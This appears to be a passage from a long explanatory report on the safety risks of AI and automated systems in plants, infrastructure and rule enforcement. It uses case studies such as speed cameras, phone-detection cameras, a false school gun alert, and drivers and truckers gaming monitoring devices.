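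**Information.** The operator needs a reading from a separate pressure sensor, because a screen that shows only the AI's conclusion gives them nothing to check it against. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, which is at least 30 times as long as thirty seconds.

The operator needs the skill to recognise a real pressure rise on the other instruments, and someone who last dealt with one three years ago, in a classroom, may not have it.

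**Authority.** If an operator needs a manager's approval for a shutdown that would lose a day's production, the phone call could use up the 30 seconds. An operator may also hesitate if managers criticised them for the last unnecessary shutdown.

More time alone would not stop people from following wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, though it seemed to make the errors larger.

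An independent safety function that closes the inlet valve at 60 bar would act after 16 seconds, before the operator has to decide. The operator's choice would then affect production but not whether the tank bursts. Bainbridge likewise concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that the plant shouldn't be built if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

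Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, criticise risk assessments that rely too heavily on people as the last barrier. They work for the energy company Equinor, which treats an operator's safety-critical task as part of a barrier, like a valve or a sensor. On that view, a company that counts on operators to reject bad advice should show how often they do.

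### What improves oversight

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice seems to help them resist misleading advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this result from a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. The pathologists also judged first, which may be one reason they gave in to wrong advice much less often than Dratsch's radiologists, though the two experiments measured different things, so the comparison is rough. Judging first takes longer, so it suits a track inspector with hours to spare better than a control-room operator.

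Rejecting the AI's advice should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. An operator who can accept advice with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it will probably accept too much of it.

Training may reduce automation bias, but the evidence is indirect. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials, and cadets at the US military academy West Point did so in 3.9 percent. The groups differed in much more than training. The cadets were also no more likely to accept correct advice, so their caution did not reflect better judgement about when to trust the AI.

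Bainbridge suggests that operators preserve their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators should learn general strategies as well as set responses. She advises against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Trainers can avoid this loss of trust by including wrong AI advice in simulator exercises, where operators expect faults.

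The Ohio State researchers recommend testing people and AI together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. Before relying on its operators to catch the AI's wrong recommendations, a company could use such a test to measure how often they do.

### When organisations lose the ability to work by hand

Companies can lose skills too. If an AI system prevents most failures, experienced operators and hand-operated valves start to look like an unnecessary expense. Suppose a waterworks loses its control system once every two years, and its operators restore the supply by hand within four hours. An AI system reduces these failures to one every ten years. The company then removes the manual controls, so the next failure cuts off the water for five days.

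| | Failures | Length of each outage | Average outage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | One in 2 years | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| With AI and manual operation | One in 10 years | 4 hours | 0.4 hours |
| With AI only | One in 10 years | 120 hours | 12 hours |

With AI only, failures are much rarer, but the average outage is six times as long as before. Managers may see only improvement for years before the first long outage.

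Many industrial security staff are already not sure that their sites could run by hand for long. The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, surveyed 696 people who work on the security of industrial control systems. Only 15 percent said their critical operations could fully sustain safe production in manual mode, without the central control system, for more than 48 hours (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Another 34 percent said their operations could partly do so, and 40 percent did not know.

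The survey was about losing central control systems, for example in a cyberattack, and not about AI. It shows how little there may be to fall back on if an AI failure also disables the controls, but it doesn't show that AI has eroded manual operation. The figures are self-assessments, and companies that sell industrial security tools sponsored the survey.

Senior executives were more optimistic. In a separate SANS survey, all respondents expected production to continue if an attacker fully compromised their office computer systems, and 62 percent expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, cautions that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not say how many executives took part. Only 58 percent of the executives' organisations require plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to run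 the plant, to attend incident exercises.

Manual operation may also depend on very few people. In the main survey, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two key staff would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. A company can test how well it would cope by running part of the plant by hand for a day. According to Hinton, 16 percent of organisations have never formally tested their resilience plans.

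### Shared suppliers and mutual dependence

When many sites use the same AI supplier, they can all fail together. Suppose 100 waterworks each break down for one day a year, at unrelated times. On an average day, about 0.3 are out of action, so three emergency crews can nearly always cope. If a faulty update from a shared supplier stops all 100 on the same day, the yearly total is still 100 days of lost service, but 97 sites have no crew.

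On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, including some at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines one by one. The update contained rules for detecting attacks, not a retrained AI model, but suppliers can distribute a new model in the same way.

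A faulty model could be harder to notice than a crash, which is obvious within minutes. An update that makes a detector miss twice as many leaks may go unnoticed until one of them causes damage. Suppliers often send an update to a few sites first, which works well for finding crashes but not for rare hazards such as leaks, because those sites may not have a single leak during the trial. Each site can protect itself better by keeping the old version, testing the new one on recorded leaks, and having a conventional alarm that the supplier can't change.

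Changing supplier is slow. When SANS asked what would happen if the main automation vendor disappeared tomorrow, 10 percent of respondents said they could operate indefinitely, and 58 percent expected to stop operating within a year. The question was about automation in general, not AI specifically.

Pendleton and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2026, argue that AI and infrastructure increasingly depend on each other. AI helps run power grids, transport and communications, but it also needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. For example, a storm might cut power to a region and to the data centre that hosts the grid operator's AI. The operator would lose the AI just when it needed help restoring power, and the data centre could not restart until the grid was running again.

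Backup generators can break this circular dependency for a while, and a grid operator can run a smaller model on its own computers. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that depend on a remote data centre and have no local substitute. Pendleton and colleagues want operators and governments to build in resilience now, because reversing course will become harder and more expensive as AI becomes embedded. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with.

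Reliance on a few AI suppliers also gives attackers a bigger target. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation to give the US AI sector that status, because one attack on it could affect many industries at once. But a large supplier may have better security staff than a small waterworks could hire. Sharing a supplier can therefore reduce the chance that any one site fails but raise the chance that they all fail together.

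### Comparing the whole system with and without AI

People fail without AI too. The track inspector near Joplin was overworked, and drivers regularly fail to see pedestrians. A fair comparison counts the mistakes people made before an AI system was introduced as well as those they make with it. It covers the whole system with and without AI, including the staff, the backups and the outages.

AI support often does well on that comparison. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people dealt with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with AI advice and some without. The advice improved performance and reduced workload. Its effect on participants' understanding of the situation is less clear. The paper's summary reports that they understood it better, but its introduction warns that they may have understood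 it less well and relied on the AI too much.

The Ohio State results give a rough idea of the trade-off. If good advice improves performance by 55 percent and bad advice reduces it by 100 percent, the AI helps on average as long as its advice is good more than about 65 percent of the time. But if its errors are concentrated in the most dangerous situations, the AI could raise average performance and still cause more deaths.

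Chris Ansell, director of the Center for Catastrophic Risk Management, argues in *The AI Two-Step* that AI is as likely to improve safety as to create new risks, and that much depends on whether a company uses it to extend people's abilities or to replace them. Ansell cites an analysis that attributes the fatal Uber crash to weak supervision and gaps in safety expertise as well as the technology. Better supervision might have prevented the death even with the same software.

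The result of a trial also depends on when it is run. A trial in an AI system's first year tests it alongside people who learned the job without it, still check its output and can take over if it fails. Ten years later, many of them will have retired, and their replacements may never have run the plant by hand. To find out whether the system still reduces risk, the company has to repeat the trial with the new staff.

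## What goes wrong when AI is made to enforce a rule?

Lawmakers and managers wrote most safety rules for people to apply. A police officer who stops a speeding driver may see a passenger in labour and escort the car to hospital instead of writing a ticket. When software enforces the rule, engineers must decide in advance what counts as a breach, how much to tolerate and which exceptions to allow, and the software then applies their decisions to everyone. Some of the clearest failures came from how programmers interpreted a rule or from what people did after an alarm, though AI cameras also sometimes mistake one object for another. Automatic enforcement can still be worthwhile, and the evidence for speed cameras is good.

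### Detecting, penalising and preventing

On a road with a 50 km/h speed limit, a roadside camera can detect a breach by measuring a car at 62 km/h and saving a picture. Software then penalises the breach automatically by reading the number plate, looking up the owner and sending a fine. A limiter in the car makes the breach impossible by stopping the engine from delivering extra power at 50 km/h.

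If a system only detects violations, a mistake does little harm because someone can delete the picture. A wrongful fine takes an innocent driver's time and money, but the authority can refund the fine. A limiter that wrongly holds a car at 50 km/h on a motorway acts immediately and could cause a collision, which nobody can undo. But only the limiter can protect a pedestrian who is about to step in front of the car, because a fine arrives days later and can only influence future driving.

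*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and warns that automating one part creates pressure to automate the next. If cameras record more offences than officers can examine, the authorities have to ignore the rest or let software judge them. Red-light camera systems can already photograph an offence and post a fine with only a cursory human check.

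According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), Hartzog considers perfect prevention even more troubling than perfect enforcement because it leaves no room for judgement. This matters more for some rules than for others. Hardly anyone needs to open a washing machine while the drum is turning, so a lock that prevents it takes away nothing of value. But drivers occasionally have a good reason to exceed a speed limit.

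### From the wording of a rule to an action

Engineers who automate a rule have to take five steps, and an error can enter at each of them.

| Step | With a speed limit | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a measurable stand-in | Use speed to represent dangerous driving | Ignoring a driver who keeps to the limit in thick fog |
| Set a threshold | Fine drivers from 11 mph over the limit | Penalising trivial breaches, or tolerating dangerous ones |
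| Perceive the facts | Measure the speed and read the number plate | Measuring the wrong car |
| Handle exceptions | Leave out ambulances | Fining someone who moved over to let an ambulance pass |
| Act | Post a fine to the owner | Fining someone who has already sold the car |

Engineers who automate a rule rarely find a perfect substitute for what it specifies. Baseball's rules define the strike zone by the batter's body, from the hollow beneath the kneecap to the middle of the torso, as the batter prepares to swing. Major League Baseball's automated system sets the bottom and top of the zone at 27 percent and 53.5 percent of the batter's height, so a player who crouches gets the same zone as one of equal height who stands upright. *Inside Baseball* (2026) draws lessons from the system for other rules, and notes that the algorithm's call is final even though people take part.

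Authorities have to choose a threshold even for speed limits, which look simpler to enforce. San Francisco's speed cameras act only when a driver is at least 11 mph over the limit. Even so, the city had issued almost 132,000 warnings by 8 July 2025, about four months after it began installing the cameras, according to *Automated Speed Enforcement Cameras Show Prevalence of Speeding* (2025), a page from the cycling campaign CalBike. A threshold of 1 mph would presumably have produced many more. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 to 2.8 metres.

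### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and two colleagues tested how much these choices matter. They gave 52 programmers the same speed data, recorded by a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute, and the same realistic list of speed limits along the route. Each programmer worked alone to write software that would find the violations and issue mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task.

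The students worked in three groups with different instructions:

- One group had to implement the letter of the law.
- Another had to implement its intent, which could mean tolerating minor violations.
- The last group received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and a spoken briefing on it.

The students' programs issued anywhere from no tickets at all to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog that quotes the paper. If a car's computer records the speed once a second and the car spends ten minutes above the limit, the strictest program would issue 600 tickets for one trip. Some students, particularly in the group that followed the letter of the law, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

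For example, suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h and the car's speed, measured each second, is 49, 52, 53, 50, 51, 57, 58 and 49.

| Programmer's interpretation | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit is an offence | 5 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit is one offence | 2 |
| The same, but only above 55 km/h | 1 |
| The same, but only above 60 km/h | 0 |

All four programs have perfect information about the car and the limit, so a better sensor would not reduce their disagreement. They disagree over questions that lawmakers never had to answer, because an officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket. The experiment also showed that a car with its cruise control set exactly to the limit can exceed it on hills, and a program that follows the letter of the law would fine the driver.

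Shay and colleagues asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by the programs they had written. All of them said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

Students without legal training do not usually build enforcement systems, and a real authority could specify the answers, as Shay and colleagues recommend. But adding a lawyer to the team is not enough. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) had 15 teams turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into software that advises the public. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter than it is. No participant recognised the errors in their own tool.

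Some attempts have gone better. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites Mlang, a system that runs the French income tax rules and passed all 476 usable tests that the tax administration's lawyers wrote for 2018. It also cites research in which legally trained people coded the same Australian copyright law differently unless they first agreed on its key terms. Tax law consists largely of formulas, so it is easier to code than most safety rules. Still, agreeing on the terms first and testing the software on cases lawyers have already decided would help with any rule.

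### Speed-limit assistance in European cars

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance. The car works out the limit from a camera that reads road signs, a digital map, or both. If the driver exceeds the limit, the car sounds or displays a warning, vibrates the accelerator pedal, makes the pedal harder to press, or reduces the engine's power. The driver can override the system by pressing harder, or switch it off until the next time the car starts.

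To gain approval, a system must show the correct limit for at least 90 percent of the distance on a test drive. A car that only just passes and covers 15,000 km a year under similar conditions would have the wrong limit for

15,000 × 0.10 = 1,500 km.

The system fails when it identifies the speed limit incorrectly. The camera may read a sign meant for a slip road, or the sticker on the back of a lorry that shows the lorry's own maximum speed. A map may not include roadworks that began yesterday. If the car reads a 130 km/h limit as 80, it warns a driver who is obeying the law. When it reads 80 as 130, it gives no warning while the driver goes much too fast, and a driver who has come to rely on it may not look for the sign.

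An error rate of up to 10 percent is tolerable only because the driver can overrule the car. If the driver could not overrule the limiter, the same misread sign would become a hazard, for example by slowing a car to 50 km/h in front of a lorry on a motorway. But a system that drivers can overrule does little to stop a driver who wants to speed.

### Phone and seat-belt cameras in Australia

Several Australian states use AI cameras to catch drivers who hold a phone or don't wear a seat belt. Queensland began in 2021. A machine-learning model picks out photos of possible offences, the supplier's staff check them, and the state revenue office checks them again before issuing a fine. The AI cuts the number of cases people must review by 98 percent, and the state issued 114,000 fines in 2024, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*.

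Human review protects drivers against false accusations, but it can't reveal the offences the AI missed. Suppose the cameras photograph a million drivers, of whom 3,000 are holding a phone. The AI discards 98 percent of the pictures, which leaves 20,000 for people to check. If it misses one phone user in five, 600 of them are among the 980,000 pictures that no reviewer sees. To estimate how many offences the AI misses, the state would have to check a random sample of the discarded pictures. In a sample of 10,000, reviewers would find about six missed phones.

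For fines, it makes sense to concentrate on false accusations, because they harm innocent people. Missed offences matter more when a government uses the cameras' figures to show that drivers have changed their behaviour.

The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that the transport department had controls to support accuracy, privacy and fairness, including human review. But the department had never specifically assessed the cameras' ethical risks, and it still had to establish whether its controls were complete and effective. That is a serious gap more than four years after the cameras were introduced, although the audit did not conclude that the fines were wrong.

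Reviewers sometimes approve wrongful fines. In the Netherlands in 2023, Tim Hansen was fined €380 for using a phone at the wheel, although the picture showed him scratching his head with an empty hand. The software had misclassified the picture, and the person who checked it agreed with the software. This may have been automation bias, since a reviewer who sees only pictures the AI has selected expects to find a phone.

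A correct picture can also lead to a wrongful penalty. In 2023, Queensland's government admitted that it had wrongly given extra penalty points to more than 1,800 drivers for seat-belt offences, and some of them lost their licences. The authorities had misapplied a rule that doubles the points for a repeat offence. Checking the pictures more carefully could not have prevented this, because the failure was in the last step, acting.

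In Victoria, the company Jenoptik runs the camera trailers and the AI, while the police propose the sites and decide whether to issue a fine (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers*, 2026). The audit found that the police did not always record why they had chosen a site, and that the government needed to do more to verify Jenoptik's performance data independently. Independent checks matter because a supplier that measures its own error rate has an interest in reporting a low one.

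Smy reports in *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* that the audit could not determine whether the Victorian cameras had improved road safety. Western Australia's figures are more encouraging. Its cameras led to about 184,000 fines in roughly six months from October 2025, and the offending they observed fell by 80 percent, according to a summary of ABC's *AI Traffic Fines Set to Net $440m in Driver Fines* (2026). If the figure is right, that is a large change in behaviour. But holding a phone is a proxy for dangerous distraction, and a driver who puts the phone down may still be arguing with someone on a hands-free call. Crash records are needed to show how much safer the roads have become.

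### The weapon alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, drew their guns on Taki Allen, a student who had been holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School. Omnilert, the system the county's schools use to search camera images for guns, had raised an alert about him, but trained staff had cancelled it within two minutes. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this sequence of events.

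| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Safety staff and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 | Police arrive, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The first failure was in perception, because the system detected a gun where there was none. Any system that looks for guns will produce some false alarms, and the human check worked as intended. The dangerous failure was in acting on the alert, which still reached the police after specialists had rejected it. Officers arrived 17 minutes after it was cancelled. By then, a possible gun in a picture had been reported as a person with a weapon.

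The Banner reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the link in a text message and enlarged the image, which could make it easy to miss a later message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. Most recipients were supposed to treat alerts as information only, but a picture of a possible gun encourages people to act. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

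A company spokesperson blamed the false alert on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general's report instead attributes it to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was holding an unidentified item near the hip. Either explanation would apply to many harmless objects. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police.

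Allen is Black, and Allen's grandfather believes race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender. That is weak evidence, because a learned model can make more errors for one group without being given anyone's race, for example if it has more trouble with dark skin in poor light. Investigators could test for this by comparing how often the system wrongly flags students of different races who hold the same objects. Even if the detector were fair, people could still be biased in how they respond to its alerts.

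### Helmets and building plans

A camera that enforces a helmet rule on a building site can be good at spotting bare heads but fail to handle the rule's exceptions. Fang and colleagues (2018) tested a learned detector on pictures from 25 construction sites and found that it identified about 95 percent of the workers without helmets. But US rules require helmets in areas where there is a danger of head injury, and a camera that looks only for bare heads will also flag someone eating lunch in a safe area. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by marking the safe areas on the camera's view.

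A more serious problem is the choice of what to measure as a stand-in for safety. A helmet with its chin strap undone can come off in a fall before the worker's head hits the ground. Suppose all 200 workers on a site wear helmets, but 60 leave the strap undone. A system that checks only for helmets reports 100 percent compliance, even though 30 percent of the workers have poor protection in a fall. A supervisor walking around the site might notice the loose straps, and might also notice that nobody has put up a barrier to stop tools from falling off the scaffolding. The barrier would protect people better than any helmet, but putting one up would not change the compliance score.

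Software can also check plans against building regulations. Most of these tools apply hand-written rules to a digital model of the building, and some use machine learning to read drawings. In 2025, Los Angeles began offering such a tool, made by Archistar, to people rebuilding after that year's wildfires. Applicants can correct mistakes before they submit, and city staff still decide whether to grant a permit, so a false alarm wastes only a few minutes of an architect's time.

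A badly chosen measurement could do more harm. US accessibility standards require a doorway to have a clear opening of at least 32 inches with the door open at a right angle, so that a wheelchair can pass. If a programmer makes the software check the width of the door itself, a 32-inch door passes. But the open door and its frame take up perhaps 2 inches, leaving a clear opening of only 30. The software would approve this mistake in every plan. Even a correct check covers only the drawing, and a builder may still fit a narrower door.

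### How automatic enforcement differs from human enforcement

Police officers and safety inspectors make many mistakes too, but an officer who misremembers a street's speed limit affects only the drivers that officer stops, while a wrong limit in a digital map affects every car that uses the map, on every trip, until someone corrects it. The advantage of a shared map is that once somebody notices the error, the correction also reaches every car.

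Errors in automated enforcement may take a long time to come to light, even when people check the results. Baltimore's speed cameras used conventional radar, and a police officer had to approve every ticket. In 2014, *The Baltimore Sun* revealed that a confidential audit of the 2012 tickets had found an error rate above 10 percent, many times what officials had claimed.

Software also cannot use discretion in an emergency that nobody foresaw. Hartzog and colleagues point out that programmers have to make all contextual decisions in advance. They can exempt ambulances, but a private car taking a heart attack patient to hospital looks like any other car. Someone can cancel an automatic fine afterwards, but a speed limiter without an override would prevent the driver from speeding to the hospital.

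Automatic systems also tend to record a missed breach as compliance. A camera system that monitors a street all day and reports no speeding gives the impression that there was none, whereas nobody would assume that about a street with no officer watching. In January 2025, a student shot and killed another at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. The system did not detect the gun, which school officials said was not clearly visible to the cameras. Until the shooting, the system would have shown the same lack of alerts as on a day when nobody brought a gun.

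### Consistency and lives saved

Human discretion can be unfair. In Florida, a speeding ticket costs about $75 more at 10 mph over the limit than at 9. According to Econofact, more than 30 percent of the drivers stopped by the state's highway patrol were ticketed for exactly 9 mph over, and less than 1 percent for 8 or 10. That many drivers can't have been going exactly 9 mph over, so officers must often have recorded a lower speed as a favour.

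They did not do this equally often for everyone. Gigafact's *Is there evidence of racial disparities in traffic stops in Florida?* (2021) reports that 34 percent of white drivers' tickets were for exactly 9 mph over the limit, compared with 25 percent of minority drivers'. Differences in how fast people drove may explain part of the gap. A camera applies the same threshold to everyone who passes it, although the authorities influence who gets fined by choosing where to put it.

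The best evidence that automatic enforcement saves lives comes from speed cameras. Wilson and colleagues (2010) reviewed 35 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical and public health research. Crashes near the cameras fell by 8 to 49 percent, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11 to 44 percent. Every study that measured crashes found a reduction, so a real benefit is very likely.

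The size of the benefit is less certain. Authorities often install cameras where there have recently been many crashes, and some of those peaks are due to chance. A junction that averages four crashes a year might have eight in a bad year, get a camera, and return to four even if the camera had no effect. Good studies allow for this by comparing junctions that got cameras with similar ones that had equally bad years but no camera. Wilson and colleagues judged the quality of the studies to be moderate at best.

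Enforcing a rule more strictly doesn't always reduce harm. Houston, Texas, switched off its red-light cameras after a referendum in 2010, which let Gallagher and Fisher (2020) compare crashes with and without them. The cameras reduced side-impact collisions, but drivers also braked harder to avoid a fine, which led to more crashes of other kinds. Gallagher and Fisher found no evidence that the cameras reduced the total number of crashes or injuries.

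Speed cameras measure a good proxy for danger, since higher speeds make crashes more likely and more severe. There is less evidence for phone and seat-belt cameras. Seat belts save lives, so cameras that persuade more people to wear them should too. To test whether phone cameras reduce crashes, Victoria could compare roads where it has used its camera trailers with similar roads where it has not, preferably after choosing some of the sites at random.

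## How do people adapt to AI enforcement, and which safeguards help?

People can learn within weeks what an automatic check measures and how long they can ignore it. Some then satisfy the check without behaving more safely, and others defeat the sensor. Employers and regulators may not notice if the system's own log is their only evidence. The most useful safeguards therefore provide evidence from outside the log, such as a random inspection or a deliberate test. Much of the best evidence comes from driver assistance and truck loggers, many of which use ordinary electronics rather than AI.

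### Learning the timing of an alarm

Some cars can steer and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver still has to watch the road. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month in cars from 2020. The cars measured attention mainly by whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If the driver didn't, the car flashed a light for up to about 15 seconds and then beeped. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

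| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the flashing light, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Times the car disabled automatic steering | 9 | 1 |

Cameras in the cars showed that the drivers had not become more attentive, although the last two rows alone would suggest they had. Around the flashing-light alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and drivers spent more time on other activities. They had learned how long they could look away before they had to nudge the wheel. In a statement quoted by Quartz, IIHS president David Harkey said that people trained to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel" will do exactly that.

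The study is good evidence that drivers adapt, but it did not measure whether they had more crashes. One driver also accounted for 12 of the 16 times a car disabled its steering. False alarms may have contributed, because the driver already had a hand on the wheel in about half of the flashing-light alerts with usable video.

Drivers may also treat whatever the system permits as safe. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people did forbidden things more often with such systems on, and believed that doing them was safer than in manual driving. But a car that permits hands-free driving may still fail to stop. The NTSB investigated two fatal collisions in which a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit the vehicle ahead. In one of them, that vehicle was stationary on a Texas motorway.

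### Defeating the sensor

Some Tesla drivers hung weights on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. The US road-safety regulator stopped the sale of one such product, but copies remained available, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla then began watching the driver's face with a camera inside the car. InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving* describes how some drivers in China fooled the camera with a small doll's head.

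A monitor can also fail when no one tries to trick it. In August 2026, China's market regulator announced a recall of 2.74 million Teslas because their monitoring gave no alert when a driver using assisted steering looked away from the road, according to Global Times' *Tesla to recall 3 million EVs in China over door-handle risk* (2026).

Factory workers have long bypassed interlocks, the switches that stop a machine when someone opens its guard. In 2006 HVBG, then the federation of German accident insurers, estimated that workers had bypassed about 37 percent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or from time to time. They often do it because the guard makes a necessary task, such as clearing a jam, slow or impossible. Adding a safe slow mode for clearing jams removes that reason for the bypass, which a camera that only detects it would leave in place.

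### Better compliance without fewer crashes

US rules limit truck drivers' working hours because tired drivers are dangerous. Since December 2017, nearly all large trucks have had to carry an electronic logging device, which records when the truck is moving. The government expected the device requirement to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller used four million roadside inspections to compare small carriers with eight large ones that had installed loggers years earlier. According to a summary from the University of Arkansas, carriers with a single truck had 43 percent fewer violations of the hours rules after the change but 26 percent more unsafe driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely. Many truckers earn more if they cover more miles, so a strict limit on hours gives them a reason to hurry.

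Crashes did not fall. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the study found 11.6 percent more accidents among independent owner-operators and 9 percent more among carriers with two to 20 trucks. The loggers may not have caused all of that increase, since a busy freight market in 2018 could also have encouraged small carriers to rush. But the lack of any reduction is a serious result for a safety rule, and it could not be seen in the loggers' records, which showed a large improvement.

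### False logs and missing reports

In December 2022, a truck ran into a slow-moving bus on a Virginia motorway and killed three people. The NTSB concluded that the truck driver was too tired to react. The carrier, Triton Logistics, had created accounts in its logging system for drivers who did not exist. A driver who had reached the limit on driving hours could log in as one of them and keep driving, while the record showed two people taking turns.

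Some electronic loggers may have made cheating easier. Manufacturers certify their own devices. CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026) reports that the US truck regulator removed 12 loggers from its registry in May 2026, and that drivers at one fleet had said in sworn statements that the fleet's logger came with a service that edited their hours on request. The regulator removed another 133 that November, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *Cracking down on fraud*.

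Carriers that inspectors had cited for tampering with electronic logging devices had an estimated crash rate 55.7 percent higher than other carriers, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations* (2026). Tampering is a useful warning sign, but it may not have caused the extra crashes, because these carriers may also neglect their brakes or hire worse drivers.

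Courts can also trust records too much. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers because its Horizon accounting software showed money missing. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in the software could have caused such shortfalls. A worker accused on the basis of a camera system's output could find it just as hard to prove that a computer was wrong, although Horizon involved neither AI nor physical safety.

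People may also stop reporting problems if a report counts against them. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the injuries that 38 construction companies recorded for the US safety regulator with those in an insurance programme. Companies with a poor safety climate left out 81 percent of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47 percent at companies with a good one. The study did not involve cameras, but a camera system could make underreporting worse if a worker who reports a near miss expects managers to search the video for a missing glove.

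### How a failing camera looks in the records

Suppose a building site has 200 workers, of whom 120 use the north entrance and 80 the south. A machine-learning system counts everyone who enters and flags anyone without a helmet. Each day, two people arrive without one at the north entrance and four at the south. After a few months of good figures, the company stops sending an inspector.

One contractor then gives its 50-person crew new green helmets, which the model mistakes for bare heads. The system now flags all 50 workers every day, though only two of them have no helmet, so 48 of the alerts are false. The supervisor gets tired of the false alerts and excludes the crew from the system. Separately, someone parks a container in front of the south camera.

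| Situation | Workers counted | Flagged without a helmet | Reported compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 200 | 6 | 97% |
| Model mistakes green helmets for bare heads | 200 | 54 | 73% |
| Supervisor excludes the crew | 150 | 4 | 97% |
| Container hides the south entrance | 120 | 2 | 98% |

In every row, six people have no helmet. The false alerts are easy to notice, but the supervisor's fix restores the usual figure while leaving a quarter of the workforce unchecked. Blocking a camera even improves the score. The only sign of trouble is a drop in the number of workers counted, so the site should compare that number with its payroll or turnstile records every day.

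A similar failure caused a fatal train crash in Washington, D.C., in June 2009. A conventional electrical detector in the track did not register a stationary train, so the automatic control system treated the track as empty and the next train ran into it. Nine people died. The detector had been failing since workers replaced a part five days earlier. The control system had recorded signs of the fault, but it produced so many similar alarms that staff did not act on them.

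### Who answers for a mistake

After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable, although it had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking. The car's human operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked car and killed a woman while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. Lawyers for the victims argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and had monitored them poorly. Tesla replied that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025, a civil jury in Miami found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million.

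It can be hard to establish who inside a company was responsible. Trucking Dive reports that Triton's chief executive and the manager in charge of drivers' hours both denied knowing about the false accounts. A log of who created each account would make such denials easier to check.

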